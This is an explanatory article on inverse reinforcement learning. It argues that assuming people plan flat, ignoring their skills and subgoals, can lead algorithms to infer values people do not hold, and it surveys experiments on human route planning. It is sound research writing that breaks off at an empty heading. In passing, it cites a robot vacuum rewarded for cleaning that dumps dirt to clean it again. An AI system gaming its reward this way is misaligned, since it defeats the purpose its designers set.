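# Hierarchical planning in people and the errors it causes when values are inferred from behaviour

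## Inferring values from behaviour and the assumption of flat planning

Someone who wants to cross a city usually starts by choosing between walking, taking a taxi and riding public transport, rather than comparing every possible path through the streets. This kind of planning is hierarchical, meaning that the person chooses among subgoals or skills first and fills in the individual actions afterwards. The example comes from *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by Cundy and Filan (2018), who asked what goes wrong when an algorithm infers people's values from their behaviour on the assumption that they plan in some other way.

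Such inference is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer decides what earns reward, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. IRL starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function, which gives each state or action a number representing what the agent values. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms for the case in which the observed behaviour is optimal. Economists had already been working on much the same question under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and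 Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields independently reached similar equations.

Researchers proposed IRL as a way of teaching human values to AI because people are bad at writing their objectives down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt, whose best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Russell later proposed that a machine should aim only to realise human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence about them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) starts from this proposal.

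The method is now used outside the laboratory, so errors in an inferred reward function also affect the behaviour of systems that act on it. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred travellers' route preferences on a road network of 200 million states. For driving, the share of suggested routes that exactly matched the traveller's own rose from about 43 to about 50 percent. Rawat and Rust report uses in robotics and self-driving vehicles. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, derived an explicit reward for language models from example answers and then trained models on that reward. In their main experiments, another language model had written the example answers.

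### The decision problem

Most IRL starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of a decision problem that unfolds in steps. It has five parts:

- a set of states S, such as the street corners where a walker might stand;
- a set of actions A, such as going north or east;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R;
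- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In IRL the observer usually knows every part except R. The observer also has a trajectory, the sequence of states the agent passed through and the actions it took.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), measures how good a single action is in the long run: it is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally ever after. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of one step to the value of the next:

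Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ over s′ of [ T(s, a, s′) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

A walker on her way home can take a lane or go round a park. Each move has a reward of −1, being home is worth 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The lane gets her home in one move, so its Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The park takes two moves, so its Q-value is −1 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10) = 6.2. A perfect planner always takes the lane.

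### Bayesian IRL and the Boltzmann rule

Two things stand in the way of reading R straight off a trajectory. People make mistakes, and many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, met both difficulties by giving up the search for a single answer. Their method starts from a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before any behaviour has come in, and updates it by Bayes' theorem into a posterior:

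P(R | trajectory) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

A reward function gains credit to the extent that it makes the observed actions probable. The product on the right, without the prior, is the likelihood. To compute it the observer needs a model of how the person gets from values to actions, and the usual choice is the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ over a′ in A of exp(β Q(s, a′))

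Under this rule, the agent is more likely to choose better actions, but no action is certain. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better one. For the walker, the lane's Q is higher by 1.8. At β = 0 she ignores the difference and takes the lane half the time. She takes it 71 percent of the time at β = 0.5, 86 percent at β = 1 and 99.5 percent at β = 3. These probabilities depend only on the product of β and the difference in Q, so a careless person with strong preferences can behave identically to a careful person with weak ones.

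The randomness can be interpreted in several ways. Ramachandran and Amir use the Q-values of a perfect planner, so, as Rawat and Rust point out, every departure from the best action counts as an error. Economists derive the same form of rule from a person who makes no errors but has passing reasons that the observer cannot see. Cundy and Filan cite a third derivation, in which the rule is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent and can put only limited effort, set by β, into finding out which action is good. They prefer a variant in which the Q-values account for the agent's own future lapses. None of these interpretations changes which alternatives appear in the denominator.

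### What flat planning means

An agent plans flat if it chooses each action by that action's long-run value, with no larger units of choice. At each step it chooses again from all the actions in A, regardless of what it was in the middle of doing.

The standard likelihood contains the assumption of flat planning in three places. It has one factor for each observed action, so a walk of forty steps counts as forty decisions. Each factor's denominator sums over every physically available action, whether or not the person thought of it. The exponent uses the value of taking one step and then continuing optimally, even if the person meant to continue differently.

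Ramachandran and Amir justify the product by assuming that the agent's policy is stationary, which means it does not change with time or with earlier actions and observations. Following a familiar route breaks that assumption. Two people with the same values and destination may turn different ways at the same corner because one of them is halfway along her usual route to the station.

The other main family of methods, maximum-entropy IRL, shares the assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form, in which the person sums reward over all future steps and picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of that sum. When each action has only one possible result, this amounts to choosing among all complete trajectories at once, which people don't do when they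 cross a city.

Work on artificial agents often contrasts flat and hierarchical planning, and hierarchy is attractive there because it saves effort. In one navigation task in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), a hierarchical agent had to plan only three large moves to reach its goal, and the flat version of the same agent needed ten times as many training episodes to get there.

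A planner can be flat and still be careless, with a low β, or short-sighted. Kim and colleagues built a short-sighted model in which the number of steps a person looks ahead varies with the situation. They fitted it to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. On episodes held back from the fitting, the model's most likely action matched the participant's 65 percent of the time in the road-crossing task and 72 percent in the driving task, compared with 55 and 63 percent for a standard method. So the usual assumption about planning fits people poorly. But the improved model is still flat, because its walkers and drivers choose one small action at a time, so its success is not evidence that people plan hierarchically.

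### The argument in four steps

IRL cannot do without some assumption about planning. The same behaviour can come from many different pairs of reward function and planning process, as Kim and colleagues note, so an observer who leaves the planning open cannot pin down the reward. The worry about hierarchy is that the usual assumption is the wrong one, and that the mistake ends up in the inferred values:

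1. People plan hierarchically. They choose among subgoals and learned skills and do not weigh every single action.
2. Their plans depart systematically from those of a flat planner with the same reward function. The departures recur in the same places, as random slips would not.
3. An algorithm that assumes flat planning can account for such a departure in only two ways, by a different reward function or by noise, which means a lower β.
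4. It can therefore settle on values that the person does not hold.

Cundy and Filan warn of "pathologically wrong values". The walker example shows how the third step leads to the fourth. Suppose she walks home round the park five evenings in a row. She learned that route years ago, never thinks of the lane, and doesn't care about the park. At β = 1, a flat planner with her real reward function would take the park route with probability 0.14 on any evening, and five times running with probability 0.00006. Assuming more noise raises the five-evening probability to at most 0.03, at β = 0, because a flat planner who prefers the lane never takes the park route more than half the time.

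Suppose, falsely, that walking through the park is worth an extra 3 to her. The park's Q-value becomes 8.9, above the lane's 8. A flat planner at β = 1 then takes the park with probability 0.71 on each evening, and on all five with probability 0.18. The false reward function fits the habit about 3,000 times better than the true one at the same β, and about six times better than pure noise. An observer who holds β at 1 and initially thought the false reward function a thousand times less likely than the true one would now favour it by about three to one. More evenings of the same habit would make the observer more confident. An occasional slip is easily explained as noise, but a habit is consistent, and the simplest explanation of consistent behaviour in a flat model is a preference.

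Each premise needs its own test. The first is a claim about psychology, so only evidence from people can support it. The second does not follow from the first. If every skill is an exact piece of the best plan, a hierarchical planner and a flat one take the same steps, and mistaking one for the other does not affect the values an observer infers. Cundy and Filan therefore study skills that suit the task well but are not exact parts of the optimal policy, such as a driver's habit of going by way of the office.

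The third premise is true of the standard likelihood by construction, because R and β are the only quantities in it that can be adjusted to fit the behaviour. It stops being true once the model can represent habits separately, as the proposed remedies allow. The fourth premise is only that false values can result, so it could hold even if the errors were rare or small. The experiments of Kim and colleagues give some reason for caution about the size of these errors. Their better model of foresight predicted people's actions more accurately, yet the reward function it inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method. In those two tasks, a mistaken assumption about how far people look ahead affected the predictions more than the inferred values.

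## Options: skills as units of choice

Whether a hierarchical planner and a flat one take different steps depends on the planner's skills, so the notion of a skill needs an exact definition. The most widely used one comes from computer science. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended the Markov decision process so that an agent can choose a course of action lasting many steps, and they called such a course of action an option. An option o has three parts:

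- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start it;
- an internal policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs;
- a termination function α(s), which gives the probability that the option stops when the agent reaches state s.

One of their examples is opening a door. The agent may start this option wherever there is a door. Under the internal policy it reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option stops once the door is open. (Many papers write β for the termination function. That β has nothing to do with the β of the Boltzmann rule.)

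A single action fits the same definition. "Step north" is an option that can start wherever stepping north is possible, selects that one action, and stops with probability 1 after one step. An option set can therefore contain both single actions and long skills, and Sutton, Precup and Singh chose the word "option" to cover both. A flat planner is an agent whose option set contains only single actions.

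An agent that has started an option usually runs it to the end before choosing again. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) calls this "call-and-return". An observer who knows the state still can't predict the agent's next action without knowing which option is running. For example, someone holding a cup just above a table may be picking it up or putting it down, and the next movement depends on which. Familiar routes therefore violate the stationarity assumption behind Bayesian IRL.

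### What an option is worth

The value of an option is the discounted reward the agent can expect while the option runs, plus the discounted value of the state in which it ends. If the option starts in state s, runs for k steps, collects rewards r₁ to rₖ and ends in state s′, then

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ + γᵏ V(s′) ]

E is the average over the possible outcomes, since the duration, the rewards and the end state can all be uncertain. V(s′) is the reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards. For an agent that always picks the best option, it equals the largest Q-value available in s′. With k = 1, the formula becomes the Bellman equation for single actions.

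The walker who goes home round the park can treat that route as one option. With the same numbers as before (−1 a move, 10 for being home, γ = 0.9), the option's value is 6.2. The Q-value of the first step towards the park is also 6.2, because a flat planner would continue along the same route. Suppose instead that her usual route adds a loop and takes three moves, although she could still get home in two. The option's value falls to −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 10 = 4.58, while the Q-value of the first step stays at 6.2. A standard IRL algorithm would use 6.2 for that step, although she is committed to a route worth 4.58.

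An agent can work out an option's value without imagining every step. It needs to know where the option is likely to end, how long it will take, and how much reward it will bring along the way. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (Botvinick and Weinstein, 2014) illustrates such an option model with buying cinema tickets online. The model gives a 95 percent chance of getting the tickets, a 3 percent chance that the film has sold out, and a 2 percent chance that the website hangs. It also includes how long each outcome usually takes and how pleasant the whole process is.

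Sutton, Precup and Singh proved that a Markov decision process with any fixed set of options forms a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which choices take varying amounts of time. Standard methods for computing values therefore still work. In one demonstration, an agent planned routes to a doorway in a grid of four rooms. Each round of computation extended correct values by only one cell when the agent planned in single steps, but two rounds were enough to find the best plan from every cell when it used skills for walking to the doorways.

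### Subgoals, fixed sequences and habits

A subgoal is a state, such as the door being open, and an option is a way of getting there. Very different options can reach the same subgoal. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid of two rooms with the start in one, the goal in the other and a doorway between them. Between the start and the doorway lay a field of cells that each gave a reward of −1 on entry. An option designed to reach the doorway in the fewest steps went straight through the field. An option designed to reach it with as much reward as possible went round the field, as did the best route to the goal. Planning with the second option was much faster than planning with single actions alone, while the first option slowed planning down. So an observer who correctly guesses that someone is heading for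 the doorway still doesn't know which path to expect.

A designer can also give an option its own reward for reaching its subgoal. Klissarov and colleagues distinguish this option reward from the environment's reward because it exists only inside the agent, to shape the skill.

A fixed action sequence is a list of actions carried out in order, like typing a memorised door code, where the fourth digit doesn't depend on what happened after the third. An option can adjust because its internal policy chooses each action based on the current state. In the four rooms, each move went in the intended direction only two times in three, so a fixed list of six moves would go entirely to plan about 9 percent of the time. A doorway option corrects for each stray move and continues towards the doorway.

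*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) says that psychologists usually call an action a habit if it persists when its outcome loses its value, or when the action no longer brings the outcome about. A man who keeps turning into the street of his old office weeks after the firm has moved is acting from habit. Someone who takes a taxi every morning but stops when fares double is using a skill that still depends on its results. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that the criterion is imperfect, because a person can also persist in an action out of confusion or forgetfulness.

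Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, favour an account in which habits resemble options, and they tested it with a two-stage decision task. In this account, a person pursuing a goal selects a whole sequence of actions as one unit, then carries it out without checking the outcomes along the way. If this account is right, a habit is an option with a fixed sequence inside, and it is insensitive to outcomes because the person does not evaluate the steps in the middle. Such a habit is especially misleading for an observer inferring values, since the person may go on repeating steps whose immediate results no longer matter to them.

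### Three standards of success

Skills reduce the computation needed for planning, but they can also rule out the best course of action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) sets out three standards for judging a hierarchical agent. An optimal policy earns the most reward of all policies in the decision problem. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of the policies that the hierarchy permits. In a recursively optimal policy, each part is the best solution to its own subtask, given the parts below it, but the parts together may not form the best policy that the hierarchy permits.

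A navigation problem from Sutton, Precup and Singh shows how much planning with skills can lengthen a route. The agent had seven skills, each of which led directly to one landmark. The shortest path to the goal took 425 steps, while the best path from landmark to landmark took 600. The 600-step path was hierarchically optimal, meaning it was the best possible for an agent that always completed its skills. When the agent could interrupt a skill as soon as another looked better, it no longer had to reach each landmark and arrived in 474 steps. They also proved that interrupting in this way never makes the expected result worse. The size of a detour therefore depends on which skills a person has and how strictly the person completes them.

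Dietterich illustrated the gap between the second and third standards with a robot that must leave a room by one of two doors and then reach a goal in the next room, in as few moves as possible. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The robot has one subtask for leaving the room and another for reaching the goal. Suppose it starts 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower one. The shortest way out of the room is by the lower door. If the robot leaves that way and then takes the shortest path to the goal, it has solved each subtask optimally, but the whole trip takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves, while going by the upper door would take only 4 + 2 = 6.

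The designer can fix this by assigning values to the first subtask's exits, −2 for the upper and −6 for the lower. But those values depend on where the goal is, so someone has to recalculate them for each new goal. Dietterich deliberately aimed for the weaker standard because it lets an agent learn a subtask such as "leave the room" once, without regard to context, and reuse it everywhere. The loss can be greater than two moves. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer lets the second subtask end either at the goal or on leaving the right-hand room. From most cells, the shortest way to finish that subtask is then to go back out through a door, so the robot moves back and forth between the rooms for ever, completing one subtask after another.

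If an agent can choose any individual action as well as its skills, and it chooses perfectly, having those skills can't make it do worse, because it can always ignore them. The best policy given the hierarchy is then also the best policy overall. This matters for the case against flat IRL because people can take individual actions. Having a clumsy skill isn't enough to make someone take a detour; they must also have a reason to choose it over the direct route.

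### Why a fallible planner goes by the station

A walker is 6 steps from her goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. She has a well-practised skill, "go to the station", which takes 5 steps and ends 3 steps from the goal. Going through the station takes 8 steps in total, so a perfect planner would go directly to the goal.

However, the walker makes slips when she chooses each step individually, so she takes an average of two steps, instead of one, for each step of progress. This would happen, for example, if one step in four took her backwards, since four steps would then bring her only two steps nearer. She makes no slips on the way to the station because she knows it by heart.

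| Route | Steps within the skill | Singly chosen steps | Cost without slips | Expected cost with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| By the station | 5 | 3 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 3 × 2 = 11 |

The detour is now the better choice. In the formula for option values, the skill gives a total reward of −5 while it runs and ends in a state worth −6, so its value is −11. The −6 accounts for the slips she will make on the last stretch. If she valued every place as a perfect planner would, with the station at −3, she would set off directly and do worse on average.

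The result doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The detour is quicker whenever a singly chosen step takes more than 5/3 moves on average, which in the example means slipping on more than one move in five. The skill doesn't have to be flawless either. If singly chosen steps take 2 moves on average, the detour is quicker as long as a step within the skill takes fewer than 1.2. But the argument does require that people carry out their skills more reliably than they make fresh choices. Cundy and Filan build this into their model, in which an agent chooses among options by the Boltzmann rule with parameter β, and each option either follows a fixed policy or selects its actions with a higher β of its own. They support the assumption by appealing to the everyday experience of having reliable skills, not to measurements.

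Slips can also happen in thought, before the walker moves. Botvinick and Weinstein simulated planners that looked for a route through the four rooms and had a 10 percent chance of losing their place at each imagined step. At that rate, a planner gets through an imagined path of 20 single steps about 12 percent of the time, and through three imagined skills about 73 percent of the time. In the simulation, planners that could imagine jumping straight to the end of a skill did far better than planners that had to picture every step, and in some cases they were the only ones that could plan successfully.

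Even a planner that makes no mistakes may stop planning too soon. Sutton, Precup and Singh ran a second version of the four-room problem, with the goal in the middle of a room and both single steps and doorway skills available. After three rounds of computation, the best plan from one corner went through a doorway to the goal. In the fourth round, a more direct route replaced it. An agent that acted after the third round would have gone through the doorway, even though it could use single steps and had no preference for doorways.

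The mental map itself can also cause detours. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, describe a planner that groups places into clusters and plans first between clusters. The coarse map leaves out some direct connections, so the planner may travel through a third cluster even when the goal is one step away. They compare this to people who go through a central place rather than take an unfamiliar short cut.

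### Exact and merely serviceable skills

All of these detours involve skills that are useful but not part of the best route. An option is an exact piece of the best policy if, from the state where the agent starts it until it stops, it selects only actions the best policy would also select. If a planner makes no slips, such options shorten its planning without changing its path.

When people sometimes slip, exact options do affect their behaviour in one way. If a six-step walk home is a single practised skill, the walker makes one decision instead of six and has fewer chances to go wrong. An observer who assumes flat planning would infer a high β, meaning that she chooses very reliably. If the observer holds β fixed, her preferences will look stronger than they are, because greater reliability and stronger preferences have the same effect on choices under the Boltzmann rule. In either case,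 the observer has no reason to infer that she likes some place along the way.

Serviceable options give such a reason. An observer who assumes flat and perfect planning sees the walker take 8 steps where 6 would do, and concludes that passing the station is worth at least 2 to her. A more careful observer, who knows how often she slips but doesn't know about her skill, counts each step as 2. The detour then comes to 16 and the direct way to 12, so this observer concludes that the station is worth at least 4. It is actually worth nothing to her, so modelling her slips correctly while leaving out the skill that makes up for them doubles the error.

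Whether a skill is exact or merely serviceable also depends on the goal. When the walker is catching a train, going to the station is exactly part of the best plan, and a flat observer interprets her route correctly. The same five steps mislead the observer when she is going somewhere else. How often the observer is misled depends on which intermediate places people adopt as subgoals and whether those places lie on the best routes to most of their destinations.

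## How people divide a task into subgoals

Psychologists usually use small maps to study how people choose subgoals. Each place is a state, each link between two places is an action, and each task is to get from a start to a goal in as few steps as possible. A person can divide such a task by grouping the places into regions or by picking out single places to aim for. Three accounts of how people do this are precise enough to yield predictions for any map.

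### Three accounts of a good division

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, define the best division as the one that makes a whole family of tasks easiest to learn. They imagine a learner that has one option for each way of leaving a region and tries out policies at random until it finds the solutions. Each division gets a score:

P(solutions | division) = Σ over policies π of [ P(solutions | π) × P(π | division) ]

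The solutions are the shortest paths for all the tasks in the family. Every policy that a division allows is equally likely in advance and either produces the solutions or doesn't, so the division's score is the share of its policies that produce them.

Suppose ten tasks all begin with the same four steps across a room, with three possible moves at each step. A flat learner has to learn these steps separately for each task, and only one combination in 3⁴⁰ (about 12 billion billion) is correct. A learner with an option for crossing the room has to learn the four steps only once, inside the option, and then pick that option in each task from four alternatives, the three moves and the option itself. One combination in 3⁴ × 4¹⁰ (about 85 million) is correct.

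Options help when many tasks can share them, but an option that few tasks can use makes every choice harder by adding an alternative. In a simulation with several rooms, options for reaching the doorways again helped, but a learner with options for reaching the corners took much longer than a flat learner. Solway and colleagues use the score as a standard to compare people's behaviour against. They don't suppose that people compute it, since that would require knowing the solutions in advance.

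Tomov and colleagues start from the environment instead. In their account, a person assumes that places belong to hidden clusters and infers the clusters from experience:

P(clusters | map, tasks, rewards) ∝ P(map, tasks, rewards | clusters) × P(clusters)

The prior, P(clusters), balances having few clusters against having small ones. The other factor assumes that links are denser within a cluster than between clusters, that a trip is more likely to end in the cluster where it began, and that places in the same cluster give similar rewards. Someone who often travels between two stations will therefore tend to put them in one cluster, even if the map has no visible boundary. Tomov and colleagues point out that the rewards of places along the way should be irrelevant to finding a short route, so their account deliberately departs from pure efficiency.

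Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, include the effort of planning directly. Heading from place s to subgoal z costs the steps of the path plus the time it takes to find that path:

R(s, z) = −E[ steps from s to z + search time ]

V(s) = max over z of [ R(s, z) + V(z) ]

Here z can be any of the person's subgoals or the goal itself, and V is zero at the goal. The best set of subgoals has the highest average V over all the tasks the person may face.

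On this account, a longer path can be the better choice. A walker in a city laid out as an open grid might plan by examining all the crossings one block away, then all those two blocks away, and so on. To find a goal 10 blocks away, she examines up to 221 crossings. Counting each examination as equal in effort to walking a block, the total is 10 + 221 = 231. If she knows a square 6 blocks from her start and 6 from her goal, she can search for the square first and then for the goal from there. Each search covers at most 85 crossings, so the total is 12 + 170 = 182. She walks two extra blocks and saves 51 examinations. The detour is worthwhile as long as examining a crossing takes at least a twenty-fifth of the effort of walking a block.

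Whether a subgoal shortens the search depends on how people search. Correa and colleagues found that a subgoal made the search longer for a planner that wanders at random, because such a planner often reaches the goal without passing through the subgoal.

### Which subgoals people choose

All three accounts predict that people will notice bottlenecks, the places one has to pass through to get from one part of a map to another. Solway and colleagues tested this with a town of ten locations, two of which joined its halves. Forty people practised for 40 or 55 minutes to learn which three locations were next to each one. They never saw a map, and nothing obvious distinguished the bottlenecks, since every location had three neighbours. Each person then chose a site for a bus stop that they would be able to ride to from anywhere in the town. After adjustment for chance, people chose the two bottlenecks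 4.4 times as often as the other locations.

A flat planner who knew the town would choose the same site for the bus stop, because it saves the most steps. So people's choice of site shows that they learned the structure of the town, but not that they plan with it. Two further experiments did not use the bus stop task. In one, ten people had to mark all the locations on a shortest route in any order, and they tended to mark the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 people judged whether a given location lay on the shortest route, and they were faster when it was a bottleneck. Both results suggest that people decide where to cross between regions before they work out the steps.

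Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, tested whether people plan hierarchically by measuring how long they took over each move. Participants learned an invented subway network and travelled through it from memory two days later, pressing a key to move between stations. The screen no longer showed which line they were on. A flat plan contains every station still to come, while a hierarchical plan such as "red line, then blue" contains only the lines. Response times among the 20 people analysed rose with the number of line changes left (p = 0.003). Once the analysis took line changes into account, the number of stations left had no detectable effect (p = 0.223). Activity in two frontal brain regions also rose with the number of line changes.

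These travellers seem to have planned by subway line, yet on 78 percent of journeys every key press took them closer to the goal. An observer who assumed flat planning would have been wrong about how they thought but would have had little reason to attribute the wrong values to them. The subway experiment therefore supports the first premise of the case against flat IRL, that people plan hierarchically, but gives little support to the second, that their paths differ from a flat planner's as a result.

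All three accounts predict that people will choose bottlenecks as subgoals, so maps with clear bottlenecks can't show which account is right. Correa and colleagues therefore computed the accounts' predictions for all 11,117 connected maps of eight places, many of which have no clear bottleneck. They then ran an experiment on 30 maps, drawn at random from the 1,676 that suited their design. The analysis included 806 people, each of whom learned one map by making 30 longer trips with short ones in between. The places appeared in random positions around a circle, so distance on the screen didn't indicate distance on the map. Afterwards, participants answered questions about which place they would set as a subgoal on a given trip, which they would visit along the way, and which they would choose for instant teleportation.

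The table shows how much better each predictor explained the answers than random choice did. Higher numbers within a column mean a better fit.

| Predictor | Subgoal | Place along the way | Teleportation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of shortest paths that pass through the place | 5,598 | 4,666 | 307 |
| Path length plus search time, searching one path at a time to increasing depths | 5,183 | 3,941 | 156 |
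| Path length plus search time, searching outwards in all directions | 4,413 | 3,403 | 55 |
| Ease of learning (Solway and colleagues) | 3,930 | 3,073 | 114 |
| Inferred clusters (Tomov and colleagues) | 3,679 | 3,056 | 102 |
| Path length plus search time, wandering at random | 687 | 1,822 | 40 |

Of the three accounts, the one based on search time did best, provided that the search used iterative deepening. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the other two, because they divide a map into regions whose boundaries researchers have to translate into single places. A simple measure called betweenness centrality, the share of shortest paths that pass through a place, did better than all three. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut for finding the subgoals that save the most search.

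This mostly helps an observer who is inferring values. If people aim for places that lie on many shortest paths, their subgoals will often add no steps to their route. Participants who named subgoals more often also tended to take shorter paths (r = −0.29).

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether people set subgoals of their own accord, because participants were told that subgoals might help. The subgoals they named were also only modestly related to the routes they had taken. On trips with several equally short routes, people had passed through the place they later named as a subgoal 75.4 percent of the time, compared with the 70.5 percent expected if they had chosen among those routes at random.

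### When the simpler plan takes a different path

Evidence for the second premise has to come from cases in which the hierarchy changes the path. In the mildest cases, a person chooses between equally short paths, and a flat planner has no reason to prefer either. Solway and colleagues gave 35 people a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. They describe the puzzle as having three regions, one for each position of the largest disc. Some problems had two shortest solutions, one crossing a single boundary between regions and the other crossing two. Seventeen people chose the single-boundary solution more often, and seven chose the other more often.

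Tomov and colleagues trained participants to have such preferences, then tested them when the preferred route was longer than the alternative. Their subway was a ring of ten stations. Participants made 80 practice trips, 60 of which repeated three fixed trips (from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7). According to the cluster account, this practice should lead people to divide the ring into three stretches. The test was a new trip from station 6 to station 1, which takes five steps in either direction. One direction crosses one boundary between the practised stretches, and the other crosses two. In a second version, the researchers removed station 10, which shortened the direction with two boundaries to four steps and left the other at five.

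| Version of the test | Steps with fewer boundaries | Steps the other way | Chose fewer boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stations, map hidden | 5 | 5 | 58 of 87 (67%) |
| Ten stations, map visible | 5 | 5 | 51 of 77 (66%) |
| Nine stations, map hidden | 5 | 4 | 53 of 78 (68%) |
| Nine stations, map visible | 5 | 4 | 52 of 119 (44%) |
| Nine stations, map visible, random practice trips only | 5 | 4 | 43 of 178 (24%) |

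With the map hidden, about two thirds of people chose the direction with fewer boundaries, even when it was a step longer. But a control group that had practised only random trips showed no clear preference for the shorter direction either, so many participants may not have known which was shorter. When the map was visible, participants could see which direction was shorter, yet practice on the fixed trips still raised the share choosing the longer one from 24 to 44 percent, a detour of one step on a four-step trip. These figures cover only first moves, because the program stopped the test trip after one key press, and each person made the choice only once.

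The size of this effect can be expressed as a value using the Boltzmann rule. With the map visible, people who had practised only random trips chose the shorter direction by 135 to 43, which gives β = 1.14 if each step lowers a route's value by 1. An observer who applied the same β to the trained group would conclude that something on the longer route was worth 0.78 of a step to them. The observer could instead explain the trained group's choices as noisier, with β at about 0.25. One choice per person isn't enough data to tell which explanation is right.

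Rewards that a traveller will never collect can also affect the route. In another experiment by Tomov and colleagues, the ten stations became gold mines, each displaying a number of points. The mines were grouped into three stretches, and all the mines within a stretch showed the same number. On the test trip only the points at the destination counted, and both directions were equally long, but 102 of 174 people (59 percent) took the direction in which the numbers changed fewer times. An observer who knew only the routes and the numbers might well try to explain the choice by the value of the mines along the way.

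In *Structuring the Environment Nudges Participants Toward Hierarchical Over Shortest Path Planning*, Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave forty people a choice between a simple plan and a short one. The participants steered an astronaut around a 9-by-9 grid to collect marked spheres. The game fixed which sphere they collected first. They could then go to a sphere of the same colour, or to one of another colour that was a step closer. In trials with only these two spheres left, starting with the same colour made the whole trip exactly one step longer, because the distance between the two spheres was the same in either order.

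People's choices depended on the layout. When spheres of each colour lay together, people chose the same colour more often than the closest sphere, with an effect size of 0.50. This means that a randomly drawn participant's count of same-colour choices would exceed another's count of closest-sphere choices about three times in four. When the colours were scattered, the preference reversed, with an effect size of −0.33. So people took an extra step when the arrangement offered a ready-made way to divide the task, and otherwise mostly avoided it. Simonelli and colleagues did not vary the length of the detour, so the experiment doesn't show how many extra steps people would take for a simpler plan.

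Asking the participants about their aims would not have helped an observer much, because in a questionnaire after the game they reported being more influenced by distance than their choices showed. Simonelli and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken the colour-by-colour route for the shortest one. In that case, they wanted to finish in few steps, as an observer who assumes flat planning would initially expect, and took longer routes only because of how they planned.

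### Reusing a part because it is already there

People can simplify a plan by dividing it into subgoals or by repeating part of it. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, made this visible by having people write their plans as programs. In each of ten puzzles, the program had to make a robot light every blue square on a grid. It could contain single actions and up to four subroutines, short sequences that the main program could call as often as needed. Participants earned 40 cents for the shortest program for a puzzle and less for longer ones. The analysis covered 171 people with little or no programming experience.

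The researchers compared two familiar principles, taking the fewest steps and writing the fewest instructions, with a model in which a subroutine becomes more likely each time the person uses it. If a program has made n calls to subroutines so far, and nₖ of them went to subroutine k, the next call goes to

- subroutine k with probability nₖ / (n + α);
- a new subroutine with probability α / (n + α).

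The number α sets how readily people write new subroutines. At α = 1, a subroutine that has received all three calls so far gets the next one with probability 3/4. The model also gives shorter programs a higher probability in general, so the preference for reuse is added to a preference for brevity.

This model predicted people's programs much better than either principle alone. It scored 26,987 on a standard measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, compared with 31,769 for fewest steps and 33,582 for fewest instructions. Adding a preference for fewer steps to the reuse model lowered the score to 25,680, so people also cared about the number of steps.

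In one puzzle, the popular program called the same subroutine three times. A rarer program was equally short and moved the robot fewer steps, but it called its subroutine only twice. This is weak evidence that people would accept a longer path themselves, because the robot's extra steps cost them nothing. In another puzzle, the popular program was longer than a rarer one that moved the robot in the same way, and writing the longer program cost money. Some people who wrote it may not have found the shorter version. People who wrote the more popular programs finished faster and needed fewer test runs, which suggests that plans with a lot of reuse are easier to think through.

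### Where people look before they move

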